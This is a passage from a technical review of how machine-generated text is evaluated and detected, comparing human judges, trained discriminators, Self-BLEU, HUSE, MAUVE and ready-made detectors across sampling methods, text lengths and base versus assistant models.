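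The table gives this discriminator's results, along with Self-BLEU, which measures how much a generator's reviews resemble one another. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts, and Self-BLEU uses the generator's other reviews as the references.

| Generator | Reviews flagged as machine | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts to Sequences | 100% | 0.90 |
| LSTM, temperature 0.5 | 99% | 0.70 |
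| Gated Contexts to Sequences | 98% | 0.73 |
| LSTM, temperature 0.7 | 93% | 0.48 |
| Attention Attribute to Sequence | 90% | 0.50 |
| LeakGAN | 87% | 0.18 |
| Google's news model | 85% | 0.17 |
| RankGAN | 66% | 0.12 |
| Scheduled sampling | 50% | 0.12 |
| SeqGAN | 50% | 0.14 |
| LSTM, temperature 1.0 | 48% | 0.19 |
| MLE SeqGAN | 41% | 0.12 |

People had the most trouble detecting reviews from Gated Contexts to Sequences, which this discriminator caught 98% of the time. They easily spotted the reviews from the GAN group, which the discriminators as a whole detected least well. The seven discriminators ranked the generators in nearly the reverse of the human order, with rank correlations from −0.66 to −0.81 against the workers' single votes and from −0.70 to −0.87 against majority votes.

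An ordinary LSTM at temperature 1.0 and scheduled sampling both did as well as SeqGAN against the discriminators, so the GANs' success should not be credited to adversarial training. The generator that did best probably had no adversarial training either, since the "MLE" in its name stands for maximum likelihood estimation, the conventional training that SeqGAN receives before its adversarial phase.

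The discriminators also failed the team's own check. The LSTM-based one flagged a smaller share of the output from Google's news model than from six of the eleven generators trained on reviews, although some of the news model's output read like fragments of company profiles. The workers ranked the news model fairly low.

Simple word-overlap measures matched human judgments much more closely. When the team compared each generated review with the ten most similar human reviews, the ranking by BLEU correlated at 0.86 with the workers' single votes.

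### Diversity as the explanation

Gârbacea and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each judge could notice. The generator with the highest Self-BLEU, Contexts to Sequences, kept producing sentences like "i love the characters and the story line". Plenty of real customers write that, so one such review gives a reader no reason for suspicion. Each worker saw ten machine reviews from twelve generators, fewer than one per generator on average, and did not know which reviews shared a source. The discriminators had trained on 22,750 reviews from each generator except the news model, enough to learn that some generators favoured the same few phrases. The one-register generator in the previous section is a similar case.

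MLE SeqGAN shows the opposite pattern. Its reviews were varied, but one praised a "sturdy program to zero manual products", and one sentence like that is enough to make a person suspect that a machine wrote the review.

Across the twelve generators, Self-BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with the share of reviews each discriminator flagged, and of −0.93 with the share flagged by single human votes. For the three versions of the LSTM, Self-BLEU rose from 0.19 to 0.70 and the share flagged rose from 48% to 99% as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

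Familiar phrasing may also help explain why repetitive text fooled people. The repetitive generators reused more phrases from the training reviews, and people tended to accept text that did so. After the task, workers said they had looked for grammatical errors, odd wording and contradictions. They also listed vagueness as a warning sign, yet they most often mistook text from the least varied generators for human writing.

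### Human votes as the answer key

The team also considered whether the training labels were wrong, since bots may have written some of the Amazon reviews that the discriminators were trained to classify as human. They evaluated the trained discriminators on the 3,600 reviews again, using the workers' majority vote as the correct label. The correlations with the human ranking became positive, although BLEU still correlated with it more strongly. The team took this as a sign that imperfect labels can bias a discriminator.

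At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The LSTM-based discriminator labelled every review from Contexts to Sequences "machine", so it is 100% accurate when scored against the true source. When the team scored the same labels against the majority human vote instead, its accuracy became the share of reviews that the majority called "machine", which is the human score for that generator. The two scores therefore have to match, and they must also be close for any other generator whose reviews the discriminator nearly always flags. The team did not retrain the discriminators on human votes, which would have shown whether they can learn to match human judgments.

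### HUSE: adding what raters cannot see

The twelve review generators differed in many ways besides diversity, so their scores can't isolate its effect. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* provides a cleaner test with a score called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

HUSE uses the two numbers that a perfect discriminator compares, a sentence's probability in human writing and its probability under the generator. The generator's probability comes directly from the model. To estimate the probability in human writing, the researchers asked 20 crowd workers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence occurred.

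Each sentence becomes a point with two coordinates, its typicality rating and its length-adjusted probability under the model. A classifier labels each point as human or machine text according to its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice this classifier's error rate, which estimates the overlap between the two sources.

The researchers also ran the classifier on the ratings alone. If it does better when the model's probabilities are added, the generator has a fault that raters can't see. For example, a headline-writing model at temperature 0.7 gave almost no probability to the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The headline looks ordinary to a rater, but the model would hardly ever have written it, so a person probably did.

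The table converts the published scores into accuracy.

| Task | Temperature | Accuracy from ratings alone | Accuracy from ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories | 1.0 | 71% | 73.5% |
| Headlines for news stories | 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.7 | 54% | 75.5% |

Lowering a model's sampling temperature made its output nearly indistinguishable from human text to a classifier that used only human ratings, but easier to detect for a classifier that also used the model's probabilities. Each comparison used the same model, so only the sampling differed. Similarly, in a test on story endings, raters scored a system that retrieved existing endings from its training data above a neural model, but the classifier that used both ratings and probabilities identified the retrieved endings without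 error.

Each condition used only 100 human and 100 generated sentences, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 73.5% to 87% is too large to dismiss. HUSE also requires access to the model's probabilities and 20 ratings per sentence. Top-k and nucleus sampling give some human sentences a probability of zero, and *MAUVE* notes that it is unclear how to apply HUSE in that case. As with any imperfect classifier, a good score can't prove that a generator matches human writing.

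### MAUVE: a distance that agrees with people

*MAUVE* reports much better agreement between statistical and human rankings. Its score, also called MAUVE, combines the two errors described in the previous section, writing what people would not write (Type I) and leaving out what they do write (Type II). Top-k and nucleus sampling can cause Type II errors by removing unlikely words.

Each error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Type I error is the average, over texts from the generator, of the logarithm of the ratio of the generator's probability to the human probability. The Type II error averages over human texts and inverts the ratio. Either error can be infinite. In the previous section's example, the Type II error is infinite because people answer 20% of emails with "No, sorry." and the program never does, so the ratio has a zero denominator.

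MAUVE avoids this by comparing each source with a mixture of the two. An equal mixture of the human and machine replies is 60% "Thanks!", 30% "Sounds good." and 10% "No, sorry." The Type I error against this mixture is 0.11 and the Type II error is 0.05. MAUVE repeats the calculation for every mixture from all-machine to all-human. It converts each error x to exp(−5x), so an error of zero becomes 1 and a very large error becomes almost 0. The score is the area under the curve of the two converted errors plotted against each other, which is about 0.74 for the email program. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

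Real texts are too varied for a table like this, so the procedure groups them first:

1. Collect 5,000 texts from the generator and a matching set of human texts.
2. Feed each text to GPT-2, which turns it into a list of numbers (an embedding) that summarises it.
3. Sort all the embeddings, human and machine together, into 500 clusters of similar texts.
4. Count the share of human texts and of machine texts in each cluster, and compute the curve from these shares.

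No one has to train a classifier, but the score can reflect only the differences that survive the embedding and the clustering.

To check MAUVE against human judgement, the researchers used eight generators, which were four sizes of GPT-2, each with unrestricted and with nucleus sampling. Crowd workers compared pairs of web-text continuations, 90 times for each pair of sources, and chose which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each generator. MAUVE's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.952 for human-like, 0.810 for interesting and 0.857 for sensible.

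*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the work, reports lower correlations of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.762 from the same human data. The newer figures use a slightly different estimate of MAUVE and are the worst correlations that result when each score moves up or down by one standard deviation. MAUVE's average scores still put only two of the 28 possible pairs of generators in a different order from the human-like ratings. In both cases MAUVE gave the higher score to a smaller model with nucleus sampling, while people favoured a larger one with unrestricted sampling. Because there are only eight generators, a correlation of 0.857 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97, even without the worst-case adjustment.

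The first paper also compared MAUVE with trained discriminators. Generators with higher MAUVE scores were harder to detect, with rank correlations of 0.956 for news articles and 0.893 for stories. The paper did not compare discriminators with human judges directly, and its results do not show whether the two agree. The human judgements were of web text, while the discriminators worked on news and stories from other generators. If all three measures had covered the same generators, MAUVE's correlations of 0.857 with human judgements and 0.956 with discriminators would imply a correlation of at least 0.67 between people and discriminators. Because the generators differed, MAUVE's correlations place no limit on how closely people and discriminators agree.

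The choice of generators may also explain why human judgments and statistical measures agreed here but conflicted in the review study. Unrestricted and nucleus sampling both produce fairly varied text, so the eight generators differed mostly in writing quality. The researchers also tried always choosing the most likely next word, which received a MAUVE score of about 0.02, but they collected no human ratings for it. The review study included several generators whose individual texts were plausible but nearly interchangeable, and such generators cause human and machine rankings to differ.

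### Newer generators and newer checks

All of these studies used generators from 2019 or earlier. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) made a similar comparison with newer generators but trained no discriminators. They ranked twelve generators, eleven of them diffusion language models, which revise all the words of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They used six statistical distances, including MAUVE, to measure how far each generator's text was from human web text. Nine people chose the better of two 35-word openings in 300 comparisons.

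Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation with the human ratings is about 0.39 for MAUVE and about 0.20 for the average rank on all six distances. With twelve generators and a few dozen comparisons for each, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In one familiar kind of disagreement, the generator with the most repetitive output, CoBit-M, came last on the statistical distances, but people placed it above three generators that did better on them. Franca and Tong point out that a generator's average rating can never exceed the rating of its best text, so rating texts one at a time can't penalise repetition.

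Two other studies cast doubt on MAUVE's original correlations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, recomputed MAUVE under their own protocol and compared it with the same 3,240 human judgements. With GPT-2 embeddings, the correlation was −0.21 for human-like, −0.19 for sensible and 0.00 for interesting. With ELECTRA embeddings, it was 0.90, 0.93 and 0.79. They attribute the poor result to the GPT-2 version's sensitivity to how much of each text it covers. *SOL* (2026) found a related weakness in the usual embedding, which comes from the last token of a text. Replacing the beginning of the text with random tokens hardly changed the score.

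Liu and colleagues also edited human-written passages, inserting contradictions in one set and harmlessly paraphrasing the other. MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings changed by about the same amount for both sets, so it was sensitive to the edits but did not distinguish those that made the text worse. It also ranked two diffusion models above two GPT-2 models, while human judges in a blind evaluation preferred GPT-2.

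*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) compares a trained classifier's estimate that a machine wrote a text with human quality ratings for 300 texts produced by different sampling methods. The rank correlation was 0.097, which is not statistically significant. Beam search was the easiest method to detect and had the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5, as expected if detectability tracked quality. But some settings of contrastive search, which avoids words that would make the text repeat itself, lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.53, close to chance, and the method still averaged only 2.30, against 3.26 for human text.

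Human rankings also depend on who is judging. The crowd workers in the review study were right two times in three, but *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 87.6% for 19 annotators judging texts from modern language models in nine languages. The study aimed to find the upper limit of human accuracy, and one of the main differences it found between human and machine text was diversity. So people may be able to notice sameness under the right conditions, though they need to see more than one text.

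Product reviews still seem to be a hard case. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor language models acting as judges could tell fake reviews from real ones, though they made different mistakes. Among genuine reviews, people were more likely than the models to call a glowing one fake, and the models did better on longer ones.

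## Experiments that vary sampling, length and discriminator

The generators in the ranking studies differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a score. Two studies from 2019 changed one thing at a time. Ippolito and colleagues kept GPT-2 fixed and varied the sampling method, the length of the excerpts and the way each excerpt began. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes news articles, and compared classifiers of several types and sizes on its output. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are out of date, but studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested most of the same effects on newer models.

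### One model, three sampling methods

Ippolito and colleagues gave people the same task as their BERT discriminators. They first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were right only about half the time even on the longest excerpts. They then recruited 22 university students and walked them through ten examples as a group. Each student read the first 16 tokens of an excerpt, guessed whether a person or a computer had written it, and guessed again each time more of the text appeared, up to 192 tokens. The excerpts came from 150 pieces of web text and 50 samples from each sampling method.

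The table gives accuracy at 192 tokens for the students, BERT and two much simpler classifiers. One uses only how often each token occurs. The other checks whether the probability GPT-2 gives the whole text is closer to the machine average or the human average.

| Sampling method | Students | BERT | Token counts | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 40) | 64% | 88% | 79% | 61% |
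| Nucleus (p = 0.96) | 77% | 81% | 60% | 63% |
| Unrestricted | 71% | 79% | 59% | 65% |

Top-k text fooled the students most often and was the easiest for BERT to detect. Both results follow from cutting off unlikely words. Unlikely words often make a reader stop, because they change the subject or state something absurd. For example, the students caught a sample that called Atlanta the information hub of "the nation's capital". A model limited to the 40 most likely words at each step makes fewer such mistakes.

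People often use unlikely words, so the absence of such words from top-k samples is a clue that a machine wrote them. Among the opening tokens of the top-k samples, the 500 most common types made up 80% of the total, while in human text and the other samples it took at least 1,100 types to reach that share. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of excerpts can detect this difference, which a reader can't notice in one paragraph. Token counts alone gave 79% accuracy on top-k text, so the classifier doesn't need to understand what the text means.

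The paper describes a general trend in which people get better at detection, and machines get worse, as sampling allows more unlikely words. The students' results fit this only loosely, because they did better on nucleus samples than on unrestricted ones, although nucleus sampling removes some of the unlikely words. Each of their figures is based on only 74 to 87 judgements of machine text. The 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus is probably real, but the smaller gaps on either side of unrestricted sampling could be due to chance. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 85% among the ten students who judged at least 25 excerpts, and two randomly chosen raters agreed on only 59% of the excerpts.

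The classifier based on total probability was least accurate on top-k text and most accurate on unrestricted text, the reverse of BERT's order. Its accuracies differ by only a few points, but they show that two automatic detectors can also rank sampling methods differently.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

BERT's accuracy on top-k samples was 88%, but its AUROC was 0.99, which is possible only if the cut-off was badly placed. The upper bound on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues used also applies to a single classifier's scores, if the total variation distance is replaced by the share of machine texts flagged minus the share of human texts flagged, at the cut-off where this difference is largest. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore requires a difference of at least 0.86, and a cut-off with that difference classifies at least 93% of a balanced test set correctly. Rounding in the published AUROC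 could lower this figure to 91%, which is still above 88%.

The top-k discriminator fell short because it favoured one of the two labels, especially on longer excerpts. The discriminator for unrestricted samples had the same problem. If the scores of human and machine texts followed two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-offs would give about 95% accuracy for top-k, 84% for unrestricted sampling and 81% for nucleus sampling. Only the nucleus discriminator reached its estimated best accuracy. Reporting accuracy at the standard cut-off of 0.5 would have made the top-k generator look about seven percentage points harder to detect than it was. Choosing the cut-off on the validation texts would have avoided most of this error.

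### Training on one sampling method and testing on another

Ippolito and colleagues tested every discriminator on every sampling method, including the top-k discriminator that did worse than guessing on unrestricted samples. In the table, rows show the training samples and columns show the test samples, all 192 tokens long.

| Trained on | Top-k | Nucleus | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
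| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Unrestricted | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

An accuracy of 43.8% means that the top-k discriminator flagged human texts about 12 percentage points more often than unrestricted samples. It had probably learned to treat a shortage of rare words as a sign of machine text, and unrestricted samples have no such shortage. On a test set that was half top-k text and half human text, the discriminator trained on unrestricted samples gave an average "machine" probability of only 7%, so it labelled almost everything "human". A lower cut-off might have recovered some accuracy, but the paper gives no AUROC for these cases.

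Nucleus sampling is a compromise between the other two methods, and the discriminator trained on it was the only one of the three that worked on text from all three methods. Training on a mixture helped with top-k text, but on the other two the mixed discriminator scored seven to ten points lower than one trained specifically for that method. When a study grades many generators with one pooled discriminator, as the product-review study did, this loss can be larger for some generators than for others.

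In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) ran a much larger version of this experiment with a newer model. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, write a counterpart to each one under 37 sampling settings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on half the texts and tested it on the other half. The table shows part of the results, averaged over similar settings. A temperature of 1 is unrestricted sampling, and higher temperatures make unlikely words more likely to be chosen.

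| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Unrestricted | Temperature above 1 | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 91% |
| Unrestricted | 88% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 54% |
| Top-k | 95% | 89% | 68% | 95% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 95% |

Discriminators still transfer unevenly between sampling methods, but the gaps are now in different places. Discriminators trained on top-k samples and on unrestricted samples now work well on each other's text. The worst failures involve high temperatures and the repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. Training on a mixture of sampling methods now almost eliminates the problem, at least for this one model.

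The same experiment gives reason to doubt that detection accuracy shows which sampling methods produce better text. When training and test settings match, detectors are 93% to 96% accurate for every type of sampling tested. Yet the text is repetitive at the lowest temperatures, nonsensical at the highest, and can pass for human writing in between. Dubois and colleagues judged this from examples and measures of word variety, without human ratings, but the differences are obvious in the examples they print.

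The classifiers may also have learned to recognise the particular collection of human texts. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human news articles in the test set with news from another source, accuracy fell to 72% on average. Some of the 95% accuracy therefore reflects that collection rather than how Llama writes.

Ready-made detectors react far more strongly to the sampling method. Binoculars, one of the best known, uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's average surprisal under the first model by the surprisal expected if the second model had chosen the words. Machine text normally gives a low ratio. Dubois and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 for Binoculars at a temperature of 0.5, 0.94 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 1.1. For top-k sampling, the AUROC fell from 0.99 at k = 10 to 0.64 at k = 1,000.

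An AUROC of 0.02 means that the detector separates human and machine text almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, because text sampled at a high temperature is more surprising than human writing. The usual single cut-off misses almost all of the high-temperature text, but adding a second cut-off to flag very high ratios would catch it.

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports that other detectors that need no training also get worse as k, p or the temperature rises, and that above a temperature of 1.2 the results can reverse. This matters in practice because current models mostly sample with few restrictions. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documented defaults of 15 models and found that the most common values were a temperature of 1 and a top-p at or near 1.

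### Length and opening words

Ippolito and colleagues cut their excerpts to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens and trained a separate BERT for each length. Longer texts hold more evidence, and accuracy on nucleus and unrestricted samples rose from about 55% at the shortest length to about 81% at the longest. Top-k samples were easier to detect at every length, with accuracy above 80% from 16 tokens onward. The students also improved as they read more, reaching 71.4% overall at 192 tokens. After reading 16 tokens, their most common answer by far was "possibly human", and they needed more text to decide on "machine" than on "human".

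The opening of the text had a large effect on detection accuracy. In one version of the data GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, and in the other it continued a single token of human web text. With top-k sampling and no prompt, the first token is always one of the same 40, so a discriminator could classify two-token excerpts with about 90% accuracy. Starting from one human token reduced this to about 65%, because the 40 most likely continuations then differ from text to text. The effect shrank with length, but at 192 tokens the discriminator for top-k text was still six percentage points less accurate with the human token than without it.

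Nucleus sampling was less sensitive to the opening token, because it chose from 3,075 tokens at the first step and from more than 500 on average afterwards. Ippolito and colleagues used only one opening token because a long human-written opening would let the classifier judge how well the text follows it, as well as how human the text looks.

Current models usually receive much more than one word before they write. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two recent models, Gemma-3n and Qwen3-235B, imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram. The models received a description of the user, either alone or with five similar threads in which that user had written. Adding the threads lowered the AUROC of the best discriminator they trained from 0.986 to 0.953, and that of a classifier trained on someone else's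 data from 0.747 to 0.656.

Length still matters too, especially for ready-made detectors. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested Binoculars on text from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at six lengths, five of which appear below. The middle column uses a separate cut-off for each length, meant to flag 5% of human texts. The last column uses a single cut-off, set on 200-token texts, for every length.

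| Length in tokens | Machine texts caught, separate cut-offs | Human texts wrongly flagged, one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The rise in false alarms comes from averaging. The score of a text is roughly an average over its tokens, and an average over 10 tokens varies more than an average over 200. The scores of short human texts are therefore more spread out, and more of them cross a fixed line. If human text has the same mean score at every length and the scores are normally distributed, a cut-off with a false-alarm rate of α at n₀ tokens has a rate of

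1 − Φ( z√(n/n₀) )

at n tokens, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A 1% rate at 200 tokens becomes 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

A fixed cut-off can also cause the opposite error. When a simpler detector based on GPT-2's probabilities used its cut-off for 200-token texts on 10-token texts, it wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts but missed more of the machine text. GPT-2 gives short human texts lower probabilities per token, so they look even less machine-like. Keeping the cut-off fixed across lengths can therefore make short machine text look easy or hard to detect, depending on the detector.

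Trained classifiers do much better on short text. On the imitated social-media posts, the best discriminator had an AUROC of 0.920 for posts of up to 50 characters, 0.976 for 50 to 150 characters and 0.990 for longer ones. Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.615, 0.671 and 0.780 on the same posts. Some of the discriminator's advantage may come from differences other than wording, since the real posts contained links about seven times as often as the generated ones.

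Other recent results also show that detectors usually do worse on short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened student essays from about 300 words to as few as 50, and all the detectors got worse, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa declining least. *READER* (2026), a detector that produces reasoning before its verdict, stayed above 90% accuracy on passages under 150 tokens, while most competitors did much worse. In Chinese, *EnsemJudge* (2026) found that detection improved with length up to about 500 characters and very little after that. Training classifiers on short texts recovered much of the loss, so a poor score on short texts may partly reflect a classifier trained on long ones.

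A classifier can also score well by measuring only length, because chatbots tend to write longer replies than people do. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) controlled for this by matching each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of it. Its fine-tuned classifiers still reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on text from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, so they did not rely on length.

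### Weak and strong discriminators

Grover came in three sizes: 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zellers and colleagues had each size write articles to match the headline, date, author and website of real news stories from April 2019. The discriminators were a version of Grover itself, GPT-2, BERT with extra training on news, and FastText, a small program that uses only words and short phrases. The team trained each discriminator on 5,000 machine-written and 5,000 human-written articles and tested it on 8,000 more. For each pair of generator and discriminator, they reported accuracy at the nucleus threshold that made detection hardest.

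| Discriminator (parameters) | Largest Grover | Medium Grover | Smallest Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover (1.5 billion) | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover (355 million) | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT (340 million) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover (124 million) | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT (110 million) | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
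| FastText (11 million) | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

How good a generator looks depends on the discriminator. The largest Grover is about as hard to detect as the hotel-review generator when FastText is the discriminator, but easy to detect when Grover is. The paper's abstract reports 92% accuracy for Grover and 73% for the best other discriminator, although the detailed results give 70.1% for the latter. The abstract concludes that Grover is the best defence against itself.

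However, size accounts for much of the gap. The best discriminator had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest of the others had 355 million. Grover's lead was 9 to 12 points among discriminators with about 350 million parameters and about 4 points among those with 110 to 124 million. Going from the medium Grover discriminator to the largest added 12 points, so size helped at least as much as being related to the generator.

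Zellers and colleagues attribute the family advantage to nucleus sampling, which cuts off the tail of unlikely words. With a threshold of 0.96, every word of a machine article comes from the top 96% of the model's probability. If the model predicts human text well, a human writer uses a word outside that range about once in 25 words. The chance that a human passage of n words contains no such word is 0.96ⁿ, which is under 2% for 100 words and practically zero for a whole article. To use this clue, a discriminator has to locate the cutoff at each word. Grover can do this well from its own probabilities, but BERT has a different model of the language and might place the cutoff elsewhere.

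Text sampled without a cut-off can still be detected. A model trains on human text but continues its own text when it generates, so small errors lead it further and further from normal writing. This is called exposure bias. With unrestricted sampling, Grover's articles became steadily less predictable than human ones as they went on. Detection was therefore hardest with a moderate cut-off, at thresholds between about 0.94 and 0.98. The hardest threshold also depended on the discriminator. It was considerably lower for the large BERT than for the Grover of similar size, so tuning the sampling method to evade one would not have found the best setting against the other.

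Accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. A discriminator trained on very few articles from the largest Grover did no better than chance. With 16 to 256 such articles, and the rest of the 5,000 from the medium-sized Grover, accuracy was about 78%. Zellers and colleagues report that it reached 98% with more than 5,000 examples, so the 92% was a lower bound.

In a second version of the test, the discriminator received a human article and a machine article with the same headline and had to pick the machine one. The largest Grover discriminator was right 98.8% of the time, and the smaller BERT's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 84.7%. Comparing two articles is easier than judging one, but Zellers and colleagues think the difference also suggests poorly placed cut-offs, the same problem BERT had on top-k text.

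With current models, detection results differ most between classifiers trained on the generator's own output and all other detectors. On the imitated social-media posts, three fine-tuned classifiers had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, while ready-made detectors and classifiers trained on other collections scored between 0.60 and 0.70. *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) reports 99.45% accuracy for a fine-tuned classifier against 72% to 96% for three ready-made tools. The same text could therefore be described as near-human or as easily detected, depending on the detector.

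General-purpose models can now also detect machine text without training on examples. Yuan and colleagues asked 15 models from three generations to label 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts from each of the same 15 models, most of them 150 to 300 words long. The models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52% accuracy, those from 2024 and 2025 averaged 60.5%, and those from 2026 averaged 93.7%. On text from GPT-5.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was right 47% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.7%. The human texts come from a public benchmark, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the task easier.

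Yuan and colleagues did not find Grover's family advantage. Compared with other text from the same generation, four of the 15 models were significantly better at detecting their own writing, three were significantly worse, and the rest showed no clear difference. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on thousands of labelled articles and started the discriminator from an earlier snapshot of the generator, while Yuan and colleagues only gave each model an instruction. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature and top-p of 1, which excludes no low-probability words, so the generator's own probabilities could not reveal a missing tail.

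Weak and strong discriminators can still agree on which generator is harder to detect, which is what a ranking by accuracy requires. All eight discriminators in the Grover study were least accurate on text from the largest generator and most accurate on text from the smallest. All nine detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues tried were worse at detecting posts from the larger model, Qwen3-235B, than posts from Gemma-3n. But the size of the gap depended on the detector. Between Gemma-3n and Qwen3-235B, AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.961 for the best trained detector and from 0.812 to 0.596 for a classifier trained on another collection of posts. A discriminator that is too weak cannot rank generators at all. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the oldest discriminators were right 51.5% of the time about text from the oldest generators and 52.6% of the time about text from the newest.

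## Base models compared with the assistant models made from them

Most chatbots people use began as base models, which have learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. Developers turn a base model into an assistant model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that raters like. Some developers publish both versions, so researchers can compare two models with the same design, size and initial training.

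Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is a useful test of whether detection accuracy measures quality, because people use the assistant for nearly all practical work. If low accuracy meant that a model's text was closer to what people want, the assistant's text should be harder to tell from human writing than the base model's.

### The same openings for both models

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared eight pairs of base and assistant models from the Llama, Tulu, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. They collected 100 human texts in each of five domains: scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. Both models in each pair continued the first 75 to 100 tokens of each text, using the same nucleus sampling (p = 0.95). The researchers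 kept only continuations whose length was within 20% of the human one, then ran existing detectors on the human, base-model and assistant-model versions.

Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, showed the largest gaps. The last two columns convert their flag rates into the highest accuracy each could reach on an equal mix of human and machine texts, assuming it never flags a human text.

| Detector | Assistant texts flagged | Base texts flagged | Highest accuracy, assistant | Highest accuracy, base |
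|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.5% | 9.2% | 99.3% | 54.6% |
| GPTZero | 84.5% | 2.9% | 92.3% | 51.5% |

If these accuracies measured quality, they would imply that the base models write almost as well as people and that post-training makes their writing much worse. Every other detector except Fast-DetectGPT also flagged assistant text more often than base text.

Anand and colleagues point out that the gap between assistant and base text was widest for the most accurate detectors. This offers limited reassurance, because they measured accuracy by how well each detector separated assistant text from human text. A detector tuned closely to the style of assistants would rank highest on that measure and also show a wide gap, even if it recognised base text poorly.

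The two models in a pair received different prompts. The base model got the raw opening, in some domains after a line such as "The following is a short story." The assistant got a chat instruction to write, for example, a news article on a given subject, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the same opening. Anand and colleagues did this because base models handle instructions badly and assistants tend to reply to raw text conversationally. As a check, they also gave three assistants the raw text alone. The assistants' flag rates were still higher than the base models', by 51 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. The prompt format may therefore explain much of the gap for some models, but not all of it.

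Base models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly or drift into nonsense, so the researchers also filtered out such degenerate continuations and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an assistant model made by Anthropic, rank the rest for the same fault. They say this makes the test conservative, but that is true only if detectors tend to miss such text. The 9.2% flag rate applies to filtered base-model text, and the rate for unfiltered text could be different.

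Anand and colleagues treat the detectors' scores as a sign of style, not as proof of authorship. On this reading, the flag rates show that assistants share a style that detectors recognise and base models mostly lack, but not that base-model text is human-like in every respect.

### Overlap with a large body of human text

For their second measure, which uses no detector, the researchers built a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts, books and news, nearly all of it from before 2023. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in the index, then averaged the lengths of these runs.

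Suppose the text is "thanks for the marmalade" and the index contains "thanks for the" and "the marmalade" but not "for the marmalade". The run starting at "thanks" is three words long, the runs starting at "for" and "the" are two words each, and the run starting at "marmalade" is one word. The average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.

| Domain | Human | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
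| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
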